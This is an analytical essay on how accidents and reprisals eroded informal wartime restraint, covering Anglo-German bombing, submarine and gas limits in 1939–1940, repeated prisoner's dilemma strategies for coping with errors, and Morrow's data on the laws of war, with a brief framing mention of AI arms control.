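# How Accidents and Retaliation Erode Restraint Between Rivals, from Area Bombing to AI Agents

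## Informal restraint between rivals, and what counts as its erosion

Rival states sometimes hold back from a way of fighting they could use, even in wartime and with no higher authority to enforce the limit. Each side holds back largely because it expects the other to do the same. This restraint can last through years of war, but it can also break down after an incident that neither government wanted.

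The Second World War contains examples of both. Before the war, governments particularly condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) traces what happened to each limit between Britain and Germany. The major powers accepted rules on submarine warfare into international law at London in 1930 and reaffirmed them in 1936. These rules forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard. No treaty covered bombing, but at the start of the war Britain and Germany agreed to spare undefended civilians and cities. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of gas, and the two governments exchanged pledges to observe it.

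The submarine limit broke down first, and by October 1939, the second month of the war, German submarines were attacking British shipping largely without restriction. The understanding on bombing held for about nine months. Britain approved a bombing offensive against Germany in May 1940, and little of the limit remained after British aircraft attacked Berlin in late August. Neither country used gas against the other, although both had prepared troops and weapons for it and there were accidents involving gas. Accidents played some part in all three cases. Because the same two countries were fighting the same war, different stakes cannot explain why the limits fared so differently.

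Artificial intelligence has raised the question again, because rival governments and companies now have AI systems that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision or help attack networks, and few enforceable agreements limit the use of these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses are possible. They note that restraint can rest on tacit agreement alone.

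### Basic terms

An *informal norm* is a shared expectation about how rivals will behave, which no court or treaty body enforces. The Anglo-German understanding on city bombing was one. The rules on submarines and gas were in treaties, but in wartime they worked in much the same way because no court could make either country comply.

Specialists usually define a norm as more than an expectation. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, so breaking one brings disapproval as well as surprise. Foreign opinion had some influence in 1939, because Hitler remembered that unrestricted submarine warfare had helped bring the United States into the previous war. But Scharre and Lamberth argue that in the heat of war, fear of the enemy's reprisal restrains armies, and an expectation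 about the enemy is enough to create that fear.

*Restraint* means not doing something that one could do and gain from, on the understanding that the rival will hold back too. Britain and Germany both showed restraint in the Second World War by not using gas against each other. A country that had no gas, or no conceivable use for it, would not have been showing restraint.

An *accident* here is an act that breaks a norm against the intention of the leaders responsible for it. On the evening of September 3, 1939, the German submarine captain Joseph Lemp torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Lemp fired deliberately, but the sinking was an accident in this sense because Hitler had ordered submarines to follow the rules, and the order had gone out again that same day.

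*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when a conflict crosses a limit that neither side's leaders intended to cross. Legro illustrates it with a story from the legend of King Arthur. Two suspicious armies are watching their leaders negotiate when a soldier draws his sword, only to kill a snake. Others see the blade, think the battle has begun, and attack.

A *reprisal* is a normally forbidden act that one side justifies as a response to the other's breach and uses to pressure the other to comply. Churchill threatened one in 1942, when he promised Stalin that Britain would use gas on Germany if Germany used it on Soviet forces. *Absorption* is the opposite response, in which one side treats a rival's breach as an accident, or ignores it, so that restraint continues. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jaslo used mustard gas, killing and injuring several Germans. The German military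 assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack and did not respond with gas.

### Why "no gas" is easier to agree on than "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Schelling explained how rivals can settle on a limit without negotiating. For example, two parachutists who land apart and cannot talk must each guess where the other is heading. If one happened to say before the jump that he would head for the highest hill, both will probably go there, even if the other thought it a stupid idea, because there was no other suggestion.

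Enemies looking for a limit in wartime have a similar difficulty. Each might accept some rule but can only guess which one the other has in mind, and a failed first attempt may spoil the chance of any limit at all. "No gas" is easy to understand, but "some gas" leaves open how much, where, and under what circumstances. Schelling listed several possible versions, including gas only against soldiers, only by defending forces, or only after a warning. Some of these might have been fairer to both sides than a complete ban. But an army that fired gas shells only in defense could not count on the enemy to infer that rule, and the enemy might respond according to a different rule of its own.

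Schelling concluded that tacit agreements require terms that differ from the alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives the two sides nothing definite to converge on. A *threshold* is a line that meets this requirement and is simple and visible enough for both sides to recognize it, and any crossing of it, without talking. One of his examples is the water between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland, which an army cannot cross gradually in the way it can advance over land.

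Schelling wrote that the Geneva Protocol gave the European powers an agreement not to use gas, which both sides could keep if they chose, but that only the threat of gas in return enforced it. The treaty alone, in his view, does not explain why they refrained.

On this account, the gas limit should have held best of the three, and it did. The submarine rule allowed submarines to sink merchant ships, but whether a sinking was lawful depended on what the submarine's captain did beforehand, which the rival government learned late or not at all. The bombing limit required crews to distinguish civilians from people who took a direct part in the war effort, from thousands of feet up and with poor navigation. Scharre and Lamberth, surveying a much longer list of weapons, also find that agreements with a clear focal point do better and that ambiguous ones risk a slippery slope to widespread use.

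Three cases are too few to settle the matter, though. Gas also differed from bombs and torpedoes in how much the armed forces wanted it, and Legro bases a rival explanation on that difference. Schelling also claimed only that the theory could help find the likely terms of an agreement, not estimate how likely the two sides are to reach one.

A sharp line also carries a risk. Schelling pointed out that leaders may respect a limit because, once it is broken, they cannot be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from widening. "No gas" had no obvious fallback, which gave both governments a reason to be careful. It also meant that if either side had chosen to treat a breach as the end of the rule, the war could have escalated very far, very quickly.

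### Erosion and what resembles it

*Erosion* is a lasting decline in how far rivals follow a norm and expect each other to follow it. The definition includes both conduct and expectation because one can change without the other. A government may keep following a norm for months after it stops trusting the enemy to do so, or it may break the norm while still expecting the enemy to follow it.

A *violation* is a single act that breaks a norm, whether or not the norm survives. Jaslo was a violation, but the limit on gas survived for the rest of the war. Scharre and Lamberth observe that even the most successful agreements, such as the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, have exceptions and violators. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) go further and argue that norms can withstand high levels of non-compliance. They re-examined four norms that other scholars had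 pronounced dead or dying, including the one against unrestricted submarine warfare, and concluded that these norms had become obsolete or been replaced or modified. They argue that a norm dies only when the whole area of activity it regulates disappears.

That is a serious objection to using the word "collapse" loosely. But it concerns the standing of norms in international society over long periods, and two particular enemies can still lose all restraint toward each other. The rule protecting merchant crews could remain law and still give a British sailor no protection in 1940.

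New technology can also undo a norm without accidents or retaliation. Scharre and Lamberth write that some agreements succeed for a time, then collapse when technology or politics changes. Submarine warfare is hard to classify. A submarine that surfaced to search a ship exposed itself to aircraft and warships, so the rule requiring such searches may have been unworkable from the start, and the incidents of 1939 may only have revealed this. But the major powers reaffirmed the rule in 1936, after the submarine campaigns of the First World War. If the technology alone was responsible, the British and German navies should also have dropped the rule at about the same time, yet Britain did not attack German merchant shipping without restriction until the spring of 1940, months after Germany began unrestricted attacks. However, the Royal Navy had little interest in using submarines against trade,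 which may explain the delay just as well.

If nobody wants to do what a norm forbids, compliance shows little about restraint. The records give reasons to think that the norm against gas did constrain people, although neither side's military was eager to use it. Legro reports that British officers disliked gas, that the Royal Air Force preferred explosives and incendiaries, and that German commanders found gas too cumbersome for fast offensives. But British officials concluded from tests in December 1939 that they had a potential weapon of great value, and planners in 1944 still thought that it might help to break a stalled front. After Jaslo, the German Foreign Ministry wanted to use the incident for propaganda. General Halder stopped it, apparently for fear of setting off gas warfare, which suggests that he thought the limit mattered.

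Behavior alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a month of sinkings looks the same under any of them. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore separate the strength of a norm from compliance with it, and look at the justifications governments give. In their example, the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against mines.

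A German naval document of September 1939 provides similar evidence. A staff officer proposed silent approval for sinking darkened ships without warning in waters where only British vessels sailed, provided that captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never forwarded such an order. Still, the officer clearly thought that the rule against such attacks had enough force to require a false entry. Justifications like these can also be very misleading. If every captain had followed the advice, the diaries would have made deliberate violations look like mistakes by captains who respected the rule.

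The kind of justification matters too. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms are likely to weaken when challengers contest the validity of their core claims, but tend to stay robust when the dispute is only about how they apply, provided it does not become permanent. Lemp's claim that he had taken the *Athenia* for an auxiliary cruiser was about how the rule applied. Other German submariners then came much closer to rejecting the rule, pointing to British defensive measures and telling their superiors that they must be free to attack merchant vessels without restriction.

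The remaining evidence is how others react. Simmons and Jo, in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, recommend examining the beliefs, rhetoric and actions of many kinds of actor, including ordinary publics and rebel groups as well as states. For restraint between two enemies, the relevant actors are only the two governments, their armed forces, and the neutral countries whose opinion they care about. Protest after a breach suggests that people still expected restraint. Silence is harder to interpret because it can mean resignation or, as with Jaslo, a deliberate decision to let the matter drop.

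These cases can be roughly told apart by their signs. After a single violation, the violator makes excuses and both sides return to restraint. When a norm erodes, the violations continue, the violators begin to argue against the rule instead of making excuses, and the victims stop planning on their rival's restraint. When technology has made a norm obsolete, officials complain about what the equipment can and cannot do, and they would do so even if the enemy had never broken the norm. An empty norm leaves almost no trace in the files, which contain no orders to observe it and no debate about whether to break it.

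These are rules of thumb. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review of the field, finds that assessments of a norm's robustness vary widely with the concepts used and often lead to competing conclusions. Much of the best evidence is also in internal papers, which historians can read decades later but the rival could not read at the time.

### From a breach to a new baseline

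If incidents do erode restraint, they must do so in four steps: a breach, an interpretation of it, a response, and a new baseline for what each side expects. The events of August 1940 show how each step is supposed to lead to the next. The breach came on the night of August 24, when twelve German bombers that had overshot their targets east of London dropped their bombs on the city. The British government interpreted the raid as calling for an answer in kind. In response, Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Further reprisals followed, and the baseline changed because neither side could any longer expect the other to spare its capital.

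This sequence can stop at any step. Three months earlier, when British bombers first struck towns in western Germany, Hitler reportedly supposed that somebody had panicked under the pressure of the fighting in France, and saw no need to retaliate in kind. A government may also recognize a breach as deliberate but decide that retaliating would do itself too much harm. Or it may retaliate once, and both sides then return to the old limit.

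Even a complete chain of events does not prove that the breach caused the erosion. Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin in July 1940, before the stray bombs fell on London, and had named September 1 as a planning date. If the attack was coming anyway, the bombs on London were little more than an occasion for it. So for each case we need to establish whether the response would have happened at that time and on that scale without the incident.

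Schelling warned that when a retaliator chooses its own method and place, the other side has trouble seeing what new limit, if any, is being offered, and so cannot accept it by staying within it. A response that stays close to the original breach is easier to interpret, but it is not necessarily safe. If each side simply copies the other's last act, a single error can set off a long series of retaliations.

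## How one mistake spreads when each side copies the other

Game theorists study this danger with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet only once and care only about points will both defect, although each would score more if both cooperated. For rival states, cooperating means keeping to a limit, such as sparing cities, and defecting means breaking it.

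Repeating the game changes the incentives, because a player who defects now may be punished for it later. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament among 14 strategies designed by game theorists. The winner was *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then does whatever the other side did last. According to *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023), Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, hitting back at any defection, and returning to cooperation as soon as the other player does. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake, and Axelrod assumed for most of his analysis that neither would.

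### One slip, move by move

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and in round 2 B means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | defects by mistake | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, A copies B's defection while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They swap roles in round 4 and in every round after that until one of them makes another mistake. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Neither player wanted a conflict, and each can truthfully say that it defects only after the other has.

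Suppose every move has the same small chance, *e*, of coming out as the opposite of what the player intended. A's move in round 3 copies B's move in round 2, which copied A's move in round 1, so every move ends a chain of copies going back to the start. After *n* copies, the probability that a move is still cooperative is ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ. The last term shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so in the long run a move is as likely to be a defection as not. In any round, A's and B's moves belong to separate chains, and errors in one don't affect the other. The players therefore spend a quarter of their time in each of four states: both cooperating, only A defecting, only B defecting, and both defecting. They cooperate half the time and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points.

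That result does not depend on the size of *e*. A lower error rate only delays the decline. If 1% of moves go wrong, the chance of cooperation falls to 75% after about 34 rounds. If 0.1% go wrong, that takes about 350 rounds. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) found that tit-for-tat players do drastically worse even when errors are arbitrarily rare.

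This calculation understates the damage in one way, because it allows errors in both directions. A player who means to retaliate sometimes cooperates by accident and ends the feud. But soldiers are more likely to break a limit by accident than to keep one by accident. If all the errors are mistaken defections, a second one can leave both players defecting for the rest of the game, with each getting 1 point a round.

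### Letting some defections pass

One mistaken defection between tit-for-tat players leads to a long series of retaliations because each defection causes exactly one more. If each caused fewer than one more on average, the series would die out. *Generous tit-for-tat* achieves this by always returning cooperation but retaliating against only some defections, chosen at random. Molander showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage without exposing the generous player to exploitation.

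The payoffs determine how much generosity is safe. A player who deliberately defects once gains 2 points, getting 5 instead of 3. If that player then cooperates again and the other retaliates, the defector loses 3 points in the next round, getting 0 instead of 3. When the other player forgives one defection in three, the expected loss is two-thirds of 3, or 2 points, which cancels the gain. With any more forgiveness, a player would gain points by cheating occasionally. For these payoffs, the generous player in Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund's *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (1997) also reciprocates two-thirds of defections.

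At this level, each defection causes two-thirds of another on average, so a single mistake leads to 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3 defections, counting the mistake itself. If errors occur in 1% of moves, about 3% of moves will be defections, and the two players will average 2.97 points, nearly as much as if they made no errors.

A government that absorbs some incidents and answers others, for whatever reason, affects its rival much as if it chose at random when to retaliate. Deciding how often to forgive is harder, because no government knows the payoffs. If the reward for cheating were 5.5 points instead of 5, the share of violations a government could safely forgive would fall from one in three to one in six. A government that misjudges how much its rival stands to gain may therefore forgive too much and invite deliberate violations, or forgive too little and let accidents spread.

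### Accepting punishment for one's own mistake

Another remedy relies on the player who made the mistake to repair it. The economist Robert Sugden proposed it in 1986, and game theorists call it *contrite tit-for-tat*. Each player keeps track of who is in good standing. Both start in good standing, and a player who defects without provocation loses it and regains it by cooperating. Defecting against someone in bad standing counts as fair punishment, so the punisher stays in good standing. A contrite player defects only to punish in this way.

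If B defects by mistake in round 2, B is in bad standing. In round 3, A punishes B, and B accepts the punishment by cooperating. In round 4, both are in good standing again and both cooperate. Each player gets 5 points over rounds 2 and 3 instead of 6. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity and contrition in computer tournaments with random errors of this kind. Generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, but contrition restored cooperation even faster among players who had.

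Contrition only works if both players agree about who was at fault. Herrera and Kydd describe a government that is fighting rebels and suspects a neighboring state of helping them. It cannot see the aid, so it judges by the strength of the rebels' attacks and may blame a neighbor that did nothing. In the game, suppose A wrongly believes that B defected in round 2. A defects in round 3 to punish B. B knows that it cooperated, so it sees A's defection as unprovoked and punishes A in round 4. By then A has gone back to cooperating because it thinks the matter is settled, so it sees B's punishment as a new offense. The two players keep alternating as tit-for-tat players do after a slip, averaging 2.5 points, and each considers itself in good standing the whole time.

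A real accident can turn into this second kind of problem if the two governments disagree about whether it was an accident. After stray German bombs fell on London in August 1940, for example, Germany would have had to accept the British raid on Berlin as deserved in order to show contrition.

Herrera and Kydd therefore looked for strategies that don't require agreement about the past. A player using the strategy that gives their article its title normally retaliates after being exploited, but cooperates again after two rounds of mutual punishment, or if the other player defected right after a round in which the first had gained by defecting. They tested it against eight other strategies in a tournament where each player scored 5 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and where slips and misperceptions each had a 10% chance of occurring. Contrite players averaged 2.17 against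 one another, hardly better than permanent conflict. Players using the new strategy averaged 3.89 against each other, and it also did best under most of the other error rates.

This tolerance allows some exploitation. Against an opponent who always defected, players using the new strategy scored only 1.67 while the opponent scored 3.18. The same opponent scored only 2.03 against contrite players. Which risk matters more depends on whether the rival is basically willing to cooperate, and the two governments are often least sure about that.

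### When each answer is slightly stronger than the last

So far the players could only copy a defection or let it pass. In a real conflict they also choose how hard to hit, and they may misjudge how hard they were hit. Suppose each side wants to return exactly the blow it received but overestimates that blow by 20%. Each retaliation is then 1.2 times as strong as the blow before it, so the tenth is about six times as strong as the first blow (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though both sides could believe they had responded proportionately.

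In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues produced this kind of escalation in a laboratory. Volunteers worked in six pairs, each person resting a left index finger under a small lever. A motor first pressed one volunteer's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. Each was told to use the same force they had just felt, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 38% per turn. At that rate, it grows about thirteenfold in eight turns.

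To find out why, the researchers tested another 12 people alone. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their right finger directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts and discounts the sensations our own movements will cause, so a force we produce feels about half as strong as the same force from outside.

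The joystick result is evidence against applying this finding directly to nations. Most of the bias disappeared once a machine came between the hand and the finger, and governments always act through machines and other people. If governments overrate the harm done to them, they must do so for other reasons. Herrera and Kydd suggest that people resent an injury more when they think it broke the rules, even if the damage is the same. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* describes research at the University of Chicago in which people retaliated against selfishness more than they rewarded generosity, even when the slight was an illusion. Neither source gives a figure for governments, so the 20% above is only an illustration.

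One possible remedy, which doesn't require knowing the cause, is to respond with less than the perceived blow. If both sides overestimate by 20%, the exchange shrinks when each responds with less than about 83% of the blow it perceives. One side can achieve this alone by responding with less than about 69%, even if the other returns everything it thinks it received. Herrera and Kydd report that earlier researchers found a similar result in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players choose how much to cooperate. Players did well by returning somewhat more cooperation than they had received.

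### How well the model fits states

The best statistical evidence comes from *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, by the political scientist James Morrow (2009), which covers the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and a team of assistants split each war into pairs of enemies and rated how each side had treated the other on nine issues, including bombing, chemical and biological weapons, prisoners, civilians, and conduct at sea. The ratings had four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance. In the 947 cases for which they had evidence, 41% showed full compliance and 6% showed noncompliance.

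Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow could compare the two sides in 1,066 cases. They were at the same level in 580 and more than one level apart in only 76. Because most of the cases fall in the top two levels, roughly a third would have matched exactly even if the sides had acted independently. But more than half matched, and the two sides' behavior was still related when Morrow controlled for factors such as the type of government and the intensity of the war.

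Morrow also estimates that once one side had committed its first violation on an issue, the other had an almost five-in-six chance of committing one within five days. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because first violations of every kind cluster in the opening days of a war, when both armies are going into action. Morrow acknowledges that the dates do not show whether the second violation was a response to the first.

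Morrow concludes that reciprocity helps to enforce the laws of war but is not tit-for-tat, because responses generally did not match the violations that prompted them. The data cannot show much more about the sequence of events, because they record only an overall judgment of each side's conduct across a whole war. They were recorded this way because nobody has a complete list of violations for even a modest number of wars.

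Morrow's study supports the model's main prediction, that restraint is weaker where mistakes and indiscipline are common. Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers cannot use unless their commanders issue them. It was worst on the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can harm. Bombing and conduct at sea, where pilots and captains have some room to break the rules, fell in between. Morrow also found that states responded to violations by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to violations that a government had ordered. We would expect this if they either could not tell the two apart or wanted to force the other government to discipline its troops.

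The ranking has other explanations, though. Armies may have wanted to use gas less than they wanted to bomb, as Legro argues for Britain and Germany. Morrow also counted a country as complying on chemical weapons if nobody had reported it using them, even if it had none, assuming it could have made some. Many of those countries were not showing restraint in the sense used here.

When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, their responses to each other's conduct were 28 to 162% stronger than in other cases. This suggests that retaliation enforces a purely informal norm less reliably than one in a ratified treaty. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, Chilton finds the explanation of the statistical tests often opaque. Chilton also doubts how far the results will apply to future conflicts, because almost every state has now ratified the main treaties and wars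 between states have become rarer.

Many real rivals also differ from the players in the game because they cannot hurt each other equally. Morrow looked at the cases where one side complied while the other committed frequent major violations. In most of them, the complying side had little means of retaliating. North Korea, for instance, could not retaliate for the bombing of its cities. Only seven cases, all concerning the treatment of wounded soldiers, seemed to involve a deliberate decision not to respond in kind. So a weaker state's failure to retaliate is little evidence that it has chosen to let a violation go, and the stronger state has less to fear from committing another.

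Most wars and arms races also involve more than two parties. Herrera and Kydd limit their model to conflicts that have two sides or can reasonably be divided into pairs. *Tit-for-tat* has no obvious meaning in a larger group, where a player may see three others cooperate and one defect. Defecting in reply may also harm the three who cooperated, and they may retaliate. *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) studies groups of any size whose members make mistakes. The number of possible outcomes to keep track of grows quickly, from four in a round between two players to 32 in a round among five.

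Finally, the model gives each player only two moves, and both players know which one counts as a defection. This fits poison gas fairly well, but bombing raids can vary in size, target and accuracy, so a government must decide whether the other side has defected at all before it decides whether to retaliate.

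## Accident: the bombing of cities, 1939 to 1942

In the air war between Britain and Germany, crews often hit the wrong place, and each government had to guess whether the other had meant it. The best-known mistake is the stray bombing of London on August 24, 1940, two weeks before Germany began bombing the city almost every night. Historians disagree about how much the mistake contributed to that campaign, and much of the answer depends on what the two air forces had already been doing.

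### Promises with a condition attached

On September 1, 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked every government that might enter the war to declare that it would not bomb civilians or unfortified cities, on the understanding that its opponents would do the same. Britain and France welcomed the appeal. Hitler replied that he had already ordered his air force to attack only military objectives. *Attitude to Roosevelt* (1939), a report in New Zealand's Gisborne Herald, quotes him as adding that the order would stand only if Germany's opponents complied. His reply was a *conditional commitment*, a pledge that its maker reserves the right to relax if a rival does not match it.

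German aircraft bombed Warsaw six times on the day of Roosevelt's appeal, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 1943). Germany argued that the Hague rules of 1907 protected only undefended cities and that Warsaw was defended. Scharre and Lamberth reply that air defenses were then so weak that any city was effectively defenseless. Richard Overy, a historian of the air war, sees the bombing in Poland as support for an advancing army, with raids on power supplies that inevitably killed civilians. Stephenson (2013), in a review of Overy's *The Bombing War*, doubts that gas and electricity works next to people's homes were military targets.

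Poland could do little in return. Scharre and Lamberth record a single Polish air attack on Germany, against a factory in Ohlau. Germany was more careful with Britain, which had a bomber force. Hitler initially forbade air attacks even on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. The RAF attacked German ships but not targets on land. According to Wang's (2026) thesis on Churchill and British bombing, *Understanding Optimism*, the RAF's Bomber Command had dropped only 68 tons of bombs by the end of March 1940. It had also dropped tens of millions of leaflets.

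Fear explains much of this restraint. Britain entered the war with 1,978 front-line aircraft against Germany's 3,609, and ministers expected to lose an exchange of raids. In September 1939 Churchill, then in charge of the navy, proposed that the RAF attack German synthetic oil plants even if Germany retaliated against Britain. The War Cabinet refused. Most of its members wanted to wait until Britain was stronger, so the restraint was fragile before any accident happened.

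### Errors and reprisals in May 1940

On May 10, 1940, the day Germany attacked in the west, German bombers on their way to France got lost and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. German propaganda blamed the Allies. Although the mistake had broken no promise to an enemy, this false claim gave the German public a grievance against the Allies.

On the night of May 11, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, an industrial town in western Germany. They returned three nights later and also bombed Aachen. Legro thinks the first raid may have been an accident. The historian H. W. Koch has speculated that Bomber Command acted on its own authority, since the War Cabinet was still debating every day whether to allow such raids. The evidence is inconclusive. Ministers showed little irritation when they heard about the raids of May 14, so they had probably approved some kind of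 limited operation by then.

Germany did not retaliate for the early British raids. According to *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study for the RAND Corporation, the commander of the German air force, Hermann Göring, wanted revenge, but Hitler dismissed the suggestion. Hitler thought that somebody might have panicked, or that the RAF might have acted without the Cabinet's permission. He also had practical reasons not to respond, since the German air force was busy helping the army in France and he expected Britain to make peace once France was beaten. Germany therefore absorbed the raids, but doing so did not require much trust in the British.

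On May 14, German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam while Dutch and German officers were negotiating the city's surrender. Sallagar writes that the German ground commander, General Schmidt, tried to call off the attack and had red flares fired when the aircraft appeared. At least half the crews apparently missed or ignored them. But Göring and his subordinate Kesselring were eager for the raid to go ahead, so it was not an accident in the sense used here. Wang describes it as terror bombing that Hitler ordered to make the Dutch surrender.

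Wang gives the number of dead as 850, Sallagar as 980, and Scharre and Lamberth as about 1,000. Allied newspapers reported 30,000.

The next day, the War Cabinet authorized an attack on oil refineries and railway yards in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. This began Britain's *strategic bombing* of Germany, meaning attacks on the country's economy and people instead of its armies. Scharre and Lamberth write that Rotterdam changed the British calculation, and the British official histories that Sallagar quotes also connect the two events. If they are right, Britain abandoned an important limit partly because of a reported death toll about 30 times too high.

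But the War Cabinet had provisionally agreed to such raids on May 13, the day before Rotterdam, even though it expected them to kill civilians. It then postponed them for three or four days to avoid German reprisals and conserve its bombers. Ministers wanted to strike before Germany could set up air bases in the Netherlands and Belgium, and before the fighting wore out Bomber Command. They also hoped to reassure the French and discourage Italy from entering the war. Stephenson reports Overy's conclusion that the desperate situation on the Western Front drove the decision, and Sallagar thinks Britain would eventually have made the same decision without Rotterdam. The Rotterdam raid did help end the hesitation. Neville Chamberlain, who had wanted to delay, said on May 15 that it would be wrong to hold back any longer. The inflated reports seem to have sped up the decision by a few days at most.

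That night, 96 British bombers set out for the Ruhr. Only 24 crews claimed to have found their targets, and 16 aircraft dropped no bombs.

### From London to Berlin and back

Both sides still observed some limits that summer. In Directive 17, which set out the air campaign against Britain, Hitler made the RAF and the aircraft industry the main targets and reserved for himself alone the right to order terror attacks in reprisal. Wang reports that German raids still killed 258 British civilians in July and 1,075 in August. Bombs hit the London suburbs of Croydon and Wimbledon on August 18 and fell on London proper for the first time on August 22.

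The crews that strayed on August 24 had been looking for aircraft factories and oil installations at Rochester and Thameshaven, about 20 miles away. They hit central London and several districts around it instead. Legro counts 12 aircraft and four deaths, but Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, wrote in his diary that a single aircraft had bombed London, and Wang also writes that only one bomber reached the center. Hitler was furious that the crews had disobeyed his orders and had them transferred to the infantry.

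Accounts of the reply also differ. On the night of August 25, about 100 bombers left for Berlin according to Legro, 89 according to Colville and 67 according to Wang. Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. Wang cites Bomber Command records in which 103 aircraft took off that night and 36 went to other targets, which leaves 67 for Berlin. Clouds hid the city from many crews. The bombs destroyed a wooden summer house in a suburb and injured two people. A second raid three nights later killed ten.

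Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, let the Berlin newspapers print six lines about the first raid. After the second, the papers told readers that Churchill had personally ordered the RAF to massacre the city's population. Wang, relying on an American correspondent's diary, writes that the German public did not know its air force was bombing London. Many Germans therefore saw the raids on Berlin as the first breach.

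Hitler responded in a public speech that if the RAF dropped two, three or four thousand kilograms of bombs, Germany would drop between 150,000 and a million in one night, at least 37 times as much. Sallagar argues that British leaders had expected Germany to share their idea of a reprisal as a blow about as heavy as the one received, and had not considered that Hitler might use a small raid to justify a far larger one.

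On September 7, German bombers attacked the docks in east London in two waves. From then until early November, they raided London every night but one, about 200 at a time. This campaign against British cities, the Blitz, lasted until May 1941 and killed 43,000 people, 28,000 of them in London, according to Overy on the Oxford University Press blog.

### What the stray bombs caused

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the accident began the spiral. In their account, each government bombed the other's cities because it believed it was retaliating, not because it had decided that it would gain, and soon neither could stop. Some of the evidence supports them. The punishment of the German crews suggests that Hitler's ban on bombing London was genuine, and the RAF set out for Berlin the night after the accident.

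This account starts too late, because by August 24 the RAF had been bombing targets in German towns for more than three months and German bombs had already fallen in London. Wang argues that the British were responding to the whole series of German attacks and could not have known which bombs had gone astray. If so, a German apology for one night's error would probably have changed little.

British leaders had reasons to suspect a mistake. Twelve aircraft causing light damage did not look like the start of a campaign against the capital. Legro adds that Britain may have known about Hitler's ban from intercepted messages, although the only evidence is an uncorroborated interview.

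This suspicion leads to a second interpretation, that the stray bombs gave Churchill a pretext. The main evidence is his July request about bombing Berlin, with its planning date of September 1. Legro adds that Churchill invited Charles Portal, the head of Bomber Command, to discuss the idea on July 20 and again on August 17. Churchill also noted that waiting for longer nights and the new Stirling bombers would be better. On July 8 he had written that only an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers could defeat Hitler.

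But Churchill's July request was also meant to let Britain respond if Germany attacked London, so it does not prove that he intended to bomb Berlin regardless. The fixed date is stronger evidence of that intention, because Churchill could not have known when London would be hit, but it may only have been a deadline for having the aircraft ready. The documents show that Churchill wanted to bomb Berlin and was prepared to do it, but not that he would have gone ahead on September 1 if Germany had left London alone.

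In 1966, the political scientist George Quester suggested that Churchill had a more calculated motive for bombing Berlin. German attacks were wearing down Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, and losing control of the air could have meant losing the war. Bombing Berlin might provoke Hitler into attacking London, which would draw German bombers away from the fighters' airfields.

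Sallagar objected that the timing is wrong, because Fighter Command was not yet in terrible shape on August 24, though it would be two weeks later. Wang's figures support this objection. They show that the number of serviceable British fighters rose from 644 at the beginning of July to 746 at the end of August. Churchill might still have been looking ahead, but Legro finds little direct evidence for the theory and suspects that it seems plausible mainly because events turned out that way.

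Overy gives the accident much less weight. He points out that the RAF had attacked targets in or near German towns on every suitable night since May 11. After weeks of sheltering, people in western Germany were demanding reprisals. The German command had already ordered raids on London as the last stage of preparation for an invasion planned for September 15, and it could easily present the first big raid as revenge.

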